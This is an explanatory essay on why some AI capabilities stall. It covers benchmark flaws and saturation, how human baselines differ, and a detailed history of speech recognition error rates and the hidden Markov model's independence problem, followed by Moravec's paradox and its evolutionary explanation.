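# Why some AI capabilities resist progress, and what stalls say about the difficulty of general intelligence

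## What it means for a capability to stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved unevenly since the field began in the 1950s. Computers gained some abilities early, while other abilities stayed far below human level for decades even though many people worked on them.

Chess and speech recognition are the standard contrast. In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the best speech recognisers with human listeners that same year. The machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear speech read aloud in a quiet room. On strings of spoken digits, which are among the easiest speech to recognise, the best machine got 0.72% of the strings wrong and people got 0.009% wrong. Phone calls were far harder. On Switchboard, a collection of phone calls between strangers,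 the early systems listed by ISIP, a speech research group, got between 45% and 54% of the words wrong. Almost anyone can follow a phone call and almost no one could beat Kasparov, yet machines beat Kasparov before they could recognise speech in phone calls as well as people do. Researchers still disagree about why, and about what such delays imply for machines with general intelligence.

### Capabilities, benchmarks and baselines

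*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Competence is having the capability, and performance is showing it on a given occasion. A system may therefore have a capability but fail a test of it because of a confusing instruction.

Researchers observe only performance, mostly through benchmarks. A benchmark is one or more sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. In speech recognition, the usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same test under stated conditions.

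General intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability of a single system to do the range of mental tasks that an educated adult can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it in similar words and divides it into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. On this scale GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. People call this a jagged profile, meaning that the same system has some abilities far above human level and others far below it.

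The definition is contested. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and criticises a similar definition for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. If general intelligence does not include motor skills, a robot's inability to fold shirts is not direct evidence that general intelligence is far off.

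A stall is a period of years in which measured performance on a task stays nearly flat and below human level, even though people keep working on it. Each part of this definition is needed because flat or disappointing curves are common, and most of them are not stalls.

### Four things that look like a stall

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, sorted 1,079 curves of record scores in computer vision and language processing by shape. In 460 the record climbed continuously, in 378 it climbed early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed flat and then jumped. They name three possible causes of a flattened curve: the technology stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the highest level the test allows. Only the first is a stall, and the curve alone does not show which cause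 applies. The counts are rough because the method put every curve into one of three groups and accepted curves as short as a year. Still, more than a fifth of the curves were classed as flat and then jumping, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that the record will stay flat.

A capability can improve steadily and still stay below human level for a long time. In *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported a lowest word error rate of 13.5% on broadcast news, down one sixth from 16.2% the year before. At that pace, a machine that makes ten times as many errors as people would need between twelve and thirteen years to catch up. Someone who checked only whether machines had reached human level would see no progress during that time.

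Benchmark scores also flatten when the remaining problems are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports, and the best score on it rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models kept failing. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some automatic checks required a function name that was not in the problem description, so correct programs failed.

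That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. A flawless programmer who had never seen the answers could therefore expect to score around 84%, only three points above the record. This limit is approximate, because the other 362 problems may also contain faults, and a model can pass a faulty check if it saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on details from the software's release notes. OpenAI switched to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but its second audit estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well. Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its own benchmark, according to the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

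In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish in principle between a stall and a ceiling. They call a benchmark stagnated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated when their scores are also near the ceiling. To compute their saturation index, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then take exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the top scores are close together relative to the standard error, but the index doesn't directly measure how close they are to the ceiling. By this measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks are saturated.

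But the index depends almost entirely on how close together the top models' scores are. On a test of 400 questions, it is 0.91 if the best model scores 80% and the fifth 76%, and 0.92 if they score 30% and 26%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that tightly clustered low scores do not mean that models have solved the task. They use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling because reliable estimates of the true ceiling are rare. To find it, somebody has to check the questions by hand, as OpenAI's engineers did.

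A capability can appear to stall because its field lost funding or a shared test. In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published a post-mortem on speech recognition, arguing that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001" and that funders then withdrew their support. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quotes and disputes this thesis. If funders did withdraw, the years that followed are poor evidence of difficulty, because fewer people were trying. The field also lost its public test for telephone speech. NIST, the US standards agency, ran public contests in which laboratories compared their systems. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists telephone conversations for the last time in 2004, and from 2005 to 2009 the contests covered only meetings. A chart of official results for phone calls therefore has no points after 2004, and a reader can easily mistake the gap for a flat line.

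**A flat score that hides progress.** This one needs some arithmetic.

### How steady gains produce a flat line and then a leap

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^20. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of success over t steps as p^t, and the task length at which it falls to one half as ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up.

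| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

When a system's success rate per step rises from 70% to 80%, it makes a third fewer errors, but a benchmark that scores only finished tasks barely changes. On a test of 100 tasks with 20 steps each, the number finished would rise from zero to about one. Raising the per-step rate from 95% to 99% would add 46 points to the score. Someone who watched only the finished tasks would report years without progress and then a sudden breakthrough, even though the underlying skill had improved all along.

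The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself. To test how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on, and it dropped faster when the researchers planted errors in the earlier turns. The planted errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering. So the true curve can be worse than p^t when errors lead to more errors, or better when the system corrects its own mistakes. In both cases it still shows very little visible success at first, then a steep climb.

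Researchers disagree about how many observed jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that small language models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer and colleagues responded in 2023 that the suddenness may be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, because smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text, improve predictably with scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the exchange.

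The critics reasonably reply that smooth measures can reward useless answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 for the sum of 4237 and 5487. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The 2022 paper had also tried partial-credit scores on three of its tasks and found the jump under every one of them. All-or-nothing scoring therefore probably accounts for many leaps, but not all. It is still worth looking for a score for each step before calling a flat score a stall.

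### Where the finish line stands

A stall also has to lie below human level, and that level depends on which people took the test and how. This is easy to see with phone calls, where researchers have measured human error unusually often. Microsoft researchers announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that their system had caught up with professional transcribers. They had sent the test recordings through the company's ordinary transcription service, where people worked from short clips of one speaker at a time and a second listener corrected the result. Saon, Kurata and colleagues doubted the figure and measured again for IBM in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers with good records played the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked their work. Stolcke and Droppo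 compared these results with older ones in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017).

| How people transcribed the calls | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Quick transcription | 9.6% |
| Microsoft: routine professional work on short clips | 5.9% |
| IBM: best of three selected transcribers, with replay and checking | 5.1% |
| Very careful repeated transcription | 4.1–4.5% |

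The top and bottom rows come from a different set of calls and measure how much transcribers disagreed with one another, so the comparison is loose. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8%, which was much better than hurried transcribers, about the same as transcribers doing routine work, and worse than careful ones.

The human baseline varied more on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers got 11.3% of the words wrong, while IBM's best transcriber got 6.8% wrong. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that context made the difference, because IBM's transcribers could hear the entire conversation. IBM's speech recognition system got 10.3% wrong, which is better than Microsoft's transcribers but about 50% more errors than IBM's best transcriber made.

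Pooling people also raises the human baseline. In one study that Lippmann reviews, single listeners misheard 0.105% of digit strings in degraded recordings, while a majority vote of three listeners got only 0.01% wrong. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline, so no single expert need be that good across all the tasks. The experts were also paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. A baseline of beginners would be much lower, and a system could pass it years earlier. Because "below human level" has no fixed meaning without details of who was tested and how, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and what resources they had.

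### Four explanations

Some stalls remain after all these checks, and there are four main explanations for them.

- The evolutionary view holds that machines struggle most with perception and movement because natural selection refined those skills for far longer than it refined reasoning; this is the usual account of Moravec's paradox, and Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, defends a version of it.
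- A second camp blames a lack of understanding: machines fail at such tasks because they do not grasp meaning, or, as Fortner wrote of speech in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted, "artificial intelligence has become prerequisite".
- Others point to resources, and say that the right methods often exist already and wait for enough computing power and data.
- The sceptical answer, which *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues for, is that no general rule separates easy tasks from hard ones, and that the apparent pattern is a selection effect, produced by which tasks researchers find interesting.

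A person can hold two of these views at once, but the views differ on questions that the record can help settle. Does the evolutionary age of a skill predict how late machines acquire it? When a system closes a long gap, does it understand more about the world in general, or has it only become good at that one task? Would the old method have succeeded with a thousand times more computing power and data, or was a new idea needed first? Does any proposed rule still hold for tasks that weren't chosen for being interesting?

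## Speech recognition: decades below human level, and how they ended

Speech recognition is the best documented of the capabilities that machines were slow to gain. Laboratories have scored it the same way for decades and focused much of their effort on one collection of phone calls, and several groups had people transcribe the same recordings. In 2010 two engineers ran an experiment to find out where the errors came from.

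### Counting the errors

*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) gives the word error rate as (S + D + I) / (S + D + C), where S, D, I and C are the numbers of wrong, missing, added and correct words.

If a caller says "please call the bank about my loan today" and the machine writes "please call up the bank about alone today", it has added "up", left out "my" and replaced "loan" with "alone". Three errors in eight spoken words make a word error rate of 37.5%, close to the rate for machines on phone calls in the 1990s.

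The word error rate can go above 100%, because added words count as errors but do not increase the number of words spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues found a transcript with a rate above 2,000%, in which OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, had got stuck repeating itself.

The score also gives every word the same weight. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) uses the example of "let's meet up Tuesday". Writing "today" for "Tuesday" and dropping "up" each count as one error, but only the first gets the day of the meeting wrong. If sentences are 20 words long, a 5% error rate could in principle mean an error in every sentence.

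### What a hidden Markov model does

Researchers first applied the hidden Markov model to speech in the 1970s, and from the late 1980s until about 2012 nearly all speech recognition systems used it. Understanding why progress stalled requires a rough idea of how the model works.

A speech recogniser looks for the words that most probably produced a sound. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* explains how Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, splits this calculation into two parts. For each candidate sentence, an acoustic model estimates the probability of the sound given that sentence, and a language model estimates the probability that anyone would say the sentence. The computer multiplies the two probabilities and picks the sentence with the highest product.

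The hidden Markov model is the acoustic half. Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, used a simple version that works like this:

1. The computer turns the sound into a series of frames, one every hundredth of a second. Each frame is a list of 39 numbers that describe the mix of frequencies at that moment and how the mix is changing.
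2. A pronouncing dictionary breaks each word into speech sounds. "Loan" has three: l, oh and n.
3. Each speech sound gets three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end, so "loan" becomes a chain of nine states. The states also depend on the neighbouring sounds, since the "oh" in "loan" differs a little from the "oh" in "coat".
4. Each state has its own probability distribution over frames. In the simplest case this is a bell curve for each of the 39 numbers.
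5. To generate a word, the model starts in the first state and draws a frame at random from that state's distribution. Then it either stays in the same state or moves to the next one, with fixed probabilities, and draws again. The word is over when it leaves the last state.

The states are called "hidden" because a recording contains only the frames. For one path through the states, the probability of the recording is the product of all the stay-or-move and frame probabilities. A sentence's acoustic score is the sum of these products over every path that fits the sentence.

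Multiplying the frame probabilities is correct only if, once the state is known, one frame gives no further information about the next. Real speech breaks this condition. Someone who holds the vowel in "loan" for a tenth of a second produces ten frames that are almost identical. If each frame, taken alone, favours a wrong word over the right one by 1.5 to 1, the model multiplies the ten ratios and ends up with odds of 58 to 1 for the wrong word, even though ten near-copies are hardly better evidence than one.

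Engineers knew about the problem and compensated by raising the language model's probability to a high power, so that the inflated acoustic evidence would not outweigh it. Wegmann and Gillick had routinely used a power of 16 for this kind of speech, whereas the right power would be 1 if the frames were independent.

*Historical Development and Future Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2007) identifies the same flaw. This report by senior researchers, from two workshops for a US government research office, calls hidden Markov models' difficulty with long stretches of sound a "prominent weakness" and blames the independence assumption. Researchers had been proposing repairs for a dozen years by then, but the unrepaired model was still standard.

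### How flat was the curve?

In the 1990s the standard hard test was the Switchboard collection of phone calls. Wegmann and Gillick recall that when Lippmann compared machines with people in 1997, machines got around 40% of the words in Switchboard wrong and people got around 4% wrong. They put the machine error rate on such speech at around 15% in 2010. Progress between those years is harder to establish because the tests changed and funding stopped.

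Around 2002 the error rate on phone calls was still 25% to 30%, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had just started a programme called EARS, which aimed to cut that rate to a fifth within five years. *STT Overview*, a talk given at a programme meeting (Woodland, 2004), lists a target average cut of 27% a year and says that decisions to continue or stop would depend on the targets.

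Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, reported a word error rate of 13.5% for 2004. This was 22.8% lower than their rate the year before, which must therefore have been about 17.5%. On the calls from the 2003 contest, IBM reached 16.1%, compared with 20.4% for the best system of 2003. The error rate fell by something like half in two or three years. This drop came just after 2001, so Fortner's essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) is wrong, at least for phone calls, to say that accuracy went flat that year.

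The measurements stop after 2004. EARS ended that year, before its five years were up, and NIST held its last contest on phone calls that October. The 15% that Wegmann and Gillick give for 2010 comes from a 2006 IBM paper describing the systems IBM built for EARS, so it is a figure for 2004. A chart that runs from 13.5% in 2004 to 15% in 2010 would show a flat line between two measurements from about the same time.

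Speech recognition kept improving, at least at first, on the tasks that NIST continued to test. Fiscus, Radde and Garofolo describe the 2005 contest on meetings, which were recorded with several microphones placed away from the speakers. The lowest error rate was 30.0%, a third below the best result of 2004. The recordings differed from year to year, so easier meetings may explain part of the drop.

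Speech researchers disagreed about whether progress had stopped. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2007 that performance on existing collections of speech "has not yet reached an asymptote", and that accuracy still rose whenever researchers added recordings. Wegmann and Gillick, of the speech company Nuance, wrote three years later that gains from more data and better training methods had slowed and "may well have run their course". Both could be right, since gains can shrink a lot in three years.

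| Year | Word error rate on phone calls | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 40% | Switchboard |
| about 2002 | 25–30% | NIST contests |
| 2003 | about 17.5% | EARS progress test |
| 2004 | 13.5% | EARS progress test |
| "2010" | about 15% | figure from a 2006 paper on EARS systems |
| 2016 | 5.8% | Switchboard calls from NIST's 2000 contest |
| 2017 | 5.1% | the same calls |

The calls differ, so the table supports only rough arithmetic. The error rate fell by about 13% a year from 1997 to 2004, taking 15% as the 2004 figure, and by about 14% a year from 2010 to 2017. If the first pace had continued, machines would have reached 5.1% around 2012 instead of 2017. By these numbers, the pause delayed that result by about five years. It came in a period when a large programme had closed and nobody was running the public test.

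Machine transcription of phone calls clearly stayed below human level for decades. The evidence that it stalled is much weaker, because a stall requires flat measurements while people keep working, and public measurements are missing for the years that look flattest. DARPA's original goal also shows how far off an ambitious schedule can be. A fivefold cut from an error rate of 25–30% would have meant 5% to 6% by about 2007, but machines didn't reach that level until 2016.

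### Shuffling real speech

Wegmann and Gillick's experiment is the most direct evidence on why speech recognizers made so many errors. Everybody in the field knew that the independence assumption was false, but they wanted to know how much it added to the error rate.

The experiment used an easy task from the early 1990s, in which people read aloud sentences from the Wall Street Journal with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The test had 578 sentences from 18 speakers, about an hour of speech. The acoustic model was deliberately small, with 1,500 states and a single set of bell curves for each, so that its failings would be easy to see. The language model was also crude, considering only one preceding word. This recogniser got 18% of the words wrong.

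First they had the hidden Markov model generate artificial speech by the five steps above, and ran the recogniser on that. The error rate was 0.2%, or 16 words in the whole test. A low rate was expected, because artificial speech of this kind satisfies every assumption of the model. But the result does not show which assumptions cause the errors on real speech. Besides independence, the model assumes that the frames follow bell curves, and real frames do not. A statistic that should have been around 19.5 under that assumption had a median of 54.9 on real speech.

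To separate the two assumptions, they used resampling, a method from statistics. They sorted the real frames by state into 1,500 urns, one for each state. Then they rebuilt the test sentences. Wherever a sentence needed a frame from a particular state, they drew one at random from that state's urn and then put it back. The result consists entirely of real sound, so it departs from the bell curves just as much as real speech does, but its frames are independent because each was drawn separately.

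The error rate on the rebuilt sentences was about 0.5%, so the wrong bell curves caused almost none of the errors. Nearly all of the 18% error rate was related to how real frames depend on one another.

They then mixed real and shuffled frames. The speech stayed in one state for an average of 3.4 frames, and they altered the frames within each of these stretches.

| Frames in each short stretch | Word error rate |
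|---|---|
| All real, in their original order | 17.7% |
| First real frame, repeated | 23.8% |
| First frame real, the rest drawn at random | 5.7% |
| First random frame, repeated | 4.4% |
| All drawn at random | 0.6% |

When the researchers discarded every real frame except the first in each stretch, about 70% of the recording, the error rate rose only from 17.7% to 23.8%. Most of the real frames added very little information to the first one in their stretch. The drop from 5.7% to 0.6% surprised the researchers more. Those two versions differ only in the first frame of each stretch, fewer than a third of all frames, yet replacing it removed 89% of the errors. So the dependence also extends across states, from one part of a sound to the next.

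An oversight in the experiments suggested why discriminative training, the field's main improvement of the 2000s, had worked. This method adjusts an acoustic model so that correct transcripts score higher than wrong ones, even if the model then describes the sounds less well. On the real sentences, it cut the error rate from 18% to 12%. On artificial speech it should have had nothing to correct, but it cut the error rate from 2.0% to 0.7%. The engineers then noticed that they had left the language model's probabilities raised to the usual power of 16. With the power set to 1, the error rate was 0.2% before discriminative training, and the training didn't change it. They concluded that on real speech, discriminative training probably compensates, crudely, for evidence that the model has counted several times.

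The same primitive language model ran in every condition of the experiment. With no grasp of meaning and a memory of one word, the machine still got more than 99% of the words right once the sounds suited its acoustic model. So the 18% was not proof that the machine needed to understand the sentences. Wegmann and Gillick offered their result as an alternative to that view.

The experiment leaves a good deal open, though, because the engineers changed the speech, not the recogniser. Shuffling makes the speech easier to recognise, since ten independent draws of a vowel contain far more information than ten near-copies. It also replaces the unusual frames of a mumbled word with typical ones, because the urns hold frames from many sentences and speakers. When the engineers drew only from the same speaker's frames, the error rate was 2.0% rather than 0.6%, although small urns may explain part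 of that difference. Even a recogniser that handled dependence perfectly might therefore not reach 0.5% on real speech. A listener who understands the sentence might also reach that rate by guessing the unclear sounds.

Newspaper sentences read aloud also differ greatly from phone calls. With larger models, the error rate on the Journal sentences fell below 6%, and Wegmann and Gillick believed that dependence caused most of the remaining errors. They suspected that casual speech has a richer pattern of dependence, but they did not test this in the study.

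Wegmann later continued the work in a project called Ouch. *Ouch* (Cohen and Wegmann, 2013) describes recognition with hidden Markov models as "maddeningly brittle". On recordings of meetings, the independence assumption again explained nearly all the errors as long as the training and test recordings came from the same kind of microphone. When the model was trained on microphones near the mouth and tested on distant ones, a second problem appeared that fixing the independence assumption would not have solved. The numbers that describe each frame changed with the room and the microphone, even when the sound was the same.

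### How deep networks cut the errors

Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft published the decisive result on phone calls in 2011. They kept the hidden Markov model's chain of states and its dictionary, but replaced the bell curves with a many-layered neural network that took in 11 neighbouring frames at once and estimated the probability of each state. On one set of phone calls, the word error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

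The best systems of the EARS years had done better than 18.5% by going over each call several times and adapting to each speaker. The Microsoft researchers compared two simpler systems that did neither. Their result impressed the field because a single change had produced such a large gain, after years in which people had worked hard for improvements of a few per cent at a time.

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM pooled their results in a paper. The networks beat the older bell-curve systems on every task, but by less on tasks other than the phone calls. The error rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5% on broadcast news and from 52.3% to 47.6% on YouTube videos. On the phone calls, an older system trained on more than six times as many hours of speech had an error rate of 18.6%, almost the same as the network's.

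The networks fixed at most part of the flaw that Wegmann and Gillick had found. A network that takes in 11 frames together can learn that they resemble one another, which a bell curve for a single frame cannot capture. But the first systems cut the error rate by a third even though they still multiplied the scores of successive frames as if these were independent. Better recognition of each sound also contributed. Wegmann and Gillick had expected this, since their error rate fell from 18% to 12% when they gave each state ten sets of bell curves instead of one. Later recognisers dropped the hidden Markov model and used one network to go from sound to text.

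Experts did not foresee this, even when Baker and colleagues reviewed the field only four years before the Microsoft result to find directions that could lead to major breakthroughs. They mentioned neural networks a few times among past techniques but left them off their list of machine-learning methods worth exploring, which included graphical models, reinforcement learning and several others. They also wrote that machines were "extremely poor" at adapting to foreign accents and would improve only after researchers understood how people process speech. The published version of their survey, *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009), still called recognition "far from being a solved problem". They were right about the state of the field and the weak point of its main model, but neural networks were about to replace a large part of that model.

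### The claims of human parity

In 2016 Microsoft claimed to have matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, but IBM then measured the human error rate at 5.1%, lower than Microsoft's system had achieved. In 2017 Microsoft announced that its system had also reached 5.1%, after adding another type of neural network and a language model that used everything said so far in the conversation. This matched IBM's best transcriber, but the most careful human transcription of other phone calls had a lower error rate. The best published machine error rate on the Switchboard calls later fell to 4.3%.

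The dispute then moved from the human score to the test itself. The Switchboard test consists of a few dozen calls, and laboratories had tuned their systems on them for years. Most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training recordings. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* adds that they are native speakers, mostly American, that the lines have little background noise, and that each speaker has a separate microphone, so voices never overlap in one recording. The test therefore lacks many of the difficulties of ordinary listening. Microsoft itself listed noisy rooms with distant microphones, accents, and languages with little training data as unsolved.

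*Is AI at human parity yet?* (Beaver, 2022) collected error rates from outside the benchmark. Commercial services got 14% to 18% of the words wrong on podcasts with native speakers in 2020, and 10% to 14% on YouTube clips in June 2022. In a study of non-native speakers learning Swedish, the average error rate across services ranged from 32% to 59%. Another study, of people with speech disorders, found error rates of 78% to 89%.

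These figures show that the 5.1% error rate did not carry over to other speech. They do not show how far machines were behind people, because Beaver's comparison did not include human transcripts of the same podcasts and learners. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* reproduces a comparison in which people also did worse on non-American accents, probably because most of the transcribers were American. Harder audio could explain most of the gap between 5% and 14%. That is less likely for the non-native speakers, since error rates of 32% and more would make an ordinary conversation almost impossible to follow.

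### Listening tests in 2025 and 2026

Noise was one of the weaknesses everyone listed, and de Oliveira and colleagues have since compared how well people and machines transcribe noisy speech. At the University of Hamburg, 20 listeners typed out recordings of about 11 seconds each, some clean and some with background noise. They could pause and replay as often as they liked. The researchers gave the same recordings to seven speech recognisers. For five of these, the table shows the share of words each got right, minus errors for added words.

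| Listener or recogniser | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper, large "turbo" version | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Whisper, small English version | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |

In noise, people made almost three times as many errors as Parakeet, the best machine. In 2007, Baker and colleagues described recognisers whose performance collapsed under changes that a human listener would barely notice. This is still true of QuartzNet, which nearly matches people on clean speech but falls to 58% in noise. The best recognisers learned from very large collections of recordings that include plenty of noise, and they no longer have this weakness.

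The human side of the comparison is weaker than the machine side. The listeners came from diverse backgrounds, and nothing suggests that they were professional transcribers. On clean recordings they got 4.9% of the words wrong, about the same as IBM's best transcriber did on phone calls, which are much harder to make out. Trained transcribers would probably have done better in the noise as well, but they would have had to avoid about two thirds of the listeners' errors to match Parakeet. The sentences in each recording also had little to do with one another, so both the listeners and the machines lost some of the context that people normally rely on.

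The researchers also ran the noisy recordings through five programs that remove noise. All five made the speech harder to recognise for human listeners and for the better machines, Parakeet and the large Whisper models, but easier for QuartzNet. A recogniser that has learned from noisy speech seems to cope better with the noise than with the distortions left by removing it.

All of this concerns one voice at a time. In harder listening conditions, the best-known recent evidence suggests that machines are still far below human level. *Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) presents an "auditory Turing test" of sound puzzles with overlapping voices, loud cafés, stretched or reversed speech, and echoes. Some of the puzzles come from audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken codes that websites once used to keep programs out. The best model, the audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 9 of 131 puzzles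 (6.9%), while human listeners solved 52%.

That is a large gap, but it rests on nine volunteers, whose scores ranged from 30% to 83%. The 917 challenges in the abstract appear to be the same 131 puzzles counted once for each of seven models. The paper gives a human completion time for only 23 challenges, so it is unclear whether people and machines took the same test. Designers of audio CAPTCHAs also choose sounds because machines fail on them, so machines will do badly on such a collection whatever their general level. GPT-4o and the Whisper versions in the test are old by the standards of late 2026. The result shows that in 2025 some widely used models failed at listening tasks that many people could do, but it provides little evidence about the best systems now.

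Noever and McKee gave the recogniser more attempts and told it the type of puzzle, for example that two people were speaking, but neither made much difference. On the puzzles with overlapping voices, accuracy improved significantly when they first ran the audio through a program that separates speakers. The recogniser could handle the words once it had one voice at a time, so the difficulty in those puzzles again lay more in the sound than in the meaning.

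## The evolutionary view: old skills are the hard ones

Speech recognisers struggled for decades with something people do without trying, and in Wegmann and Gillick's experiment nearly all the errors came from how the machine handled sound. Roboticists had already run into the same trouble with seeing and moving. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching a one-year-old's perception and movement was "difficult or impossible" (quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). People now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

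*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts how robotics lagged behind machine reasoning. By 1965, computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to such computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Some twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot built at the time to move the pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

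### Minsky, Brooks and Pinker

Three other well-known researchers made much the same observation, but they did not all explain it in the same way.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, helped build a block-stacking robot at MIT in the late 1960s. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, Minsky (1986) recalled that it needed hundreds of small programs, for instance to find the edges of a block, to recognise the robot's own hand and to check by touch that things were where they appeared to be. The robot also had to avoid reusing blocks already in the tower, which had little to do with sight or touch and which people regard as common sense. Minsky thought that thousands or even millions of small mental processes might lie behind such common sense, and concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". He did not connect this point about awareness to evolution there.

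Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, blamed early researchers' idea of intelligence. He wrote in 2002 that they had equated it with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus, and had not counted what a small child does, such as telling a cup from a chair. In the 1980s Brooks had gone to the other extreme and set out to build robots that only sensed and acted.

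The best-known wording comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He gave four examples of things any four-year-old can do: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. He also predicted that machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

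The evolutionary explanation does not fit question answering well, because language is much younger than walking or seeing. To show how hard answering questions was for machines, Pinker suggested asking one whether zebras wear underwear. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, which makes the receptionist the least secure of the three workers he considered safe.

### Moravec's argument

Moravec's explanation has two premises and a conclusion.

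1. Natural selection has worked on some skills for far longer than on others. Moravec put seeing and moving at hundreds of millions of years, and rational thought at perhaps less than 100,000.
2. The longer selection has worked on a skill, the better the brain performs it. The skill comes to feel effortless, and a machine has to do more to match it.
3. So skills that feel effortless will tend to be hard for machines, while skills that take effort need not be.

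The conclusion is deliberately asymmetric, because a task that people find hard may be either easy or hard for a machine.

Moravec's favourite illustration was arithmetic. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he noted that a computer adds numbers with as few switches as possible, whereas a person doing sums strains tens of billions of nerve cells, which evolved for seeing and moving, to handle about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times faster than the early computers. William Shanks published the longest hand calculation of pi in 1873, after several years of work, and it was wrong after the 527th digit. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Sums feel hard because the brain is badly suited to them, so how hard they feel is little guide to how complex they are.

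Part of the paradox therefore comes from using people as the baseline. People are poor at arithmetic and very good at vision, so a machine of middling ability in both would look brilliant at arithmetic and hopeless at vision. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* still relies on this form of the argument in 2026: evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and chess falls outside that specialisation.

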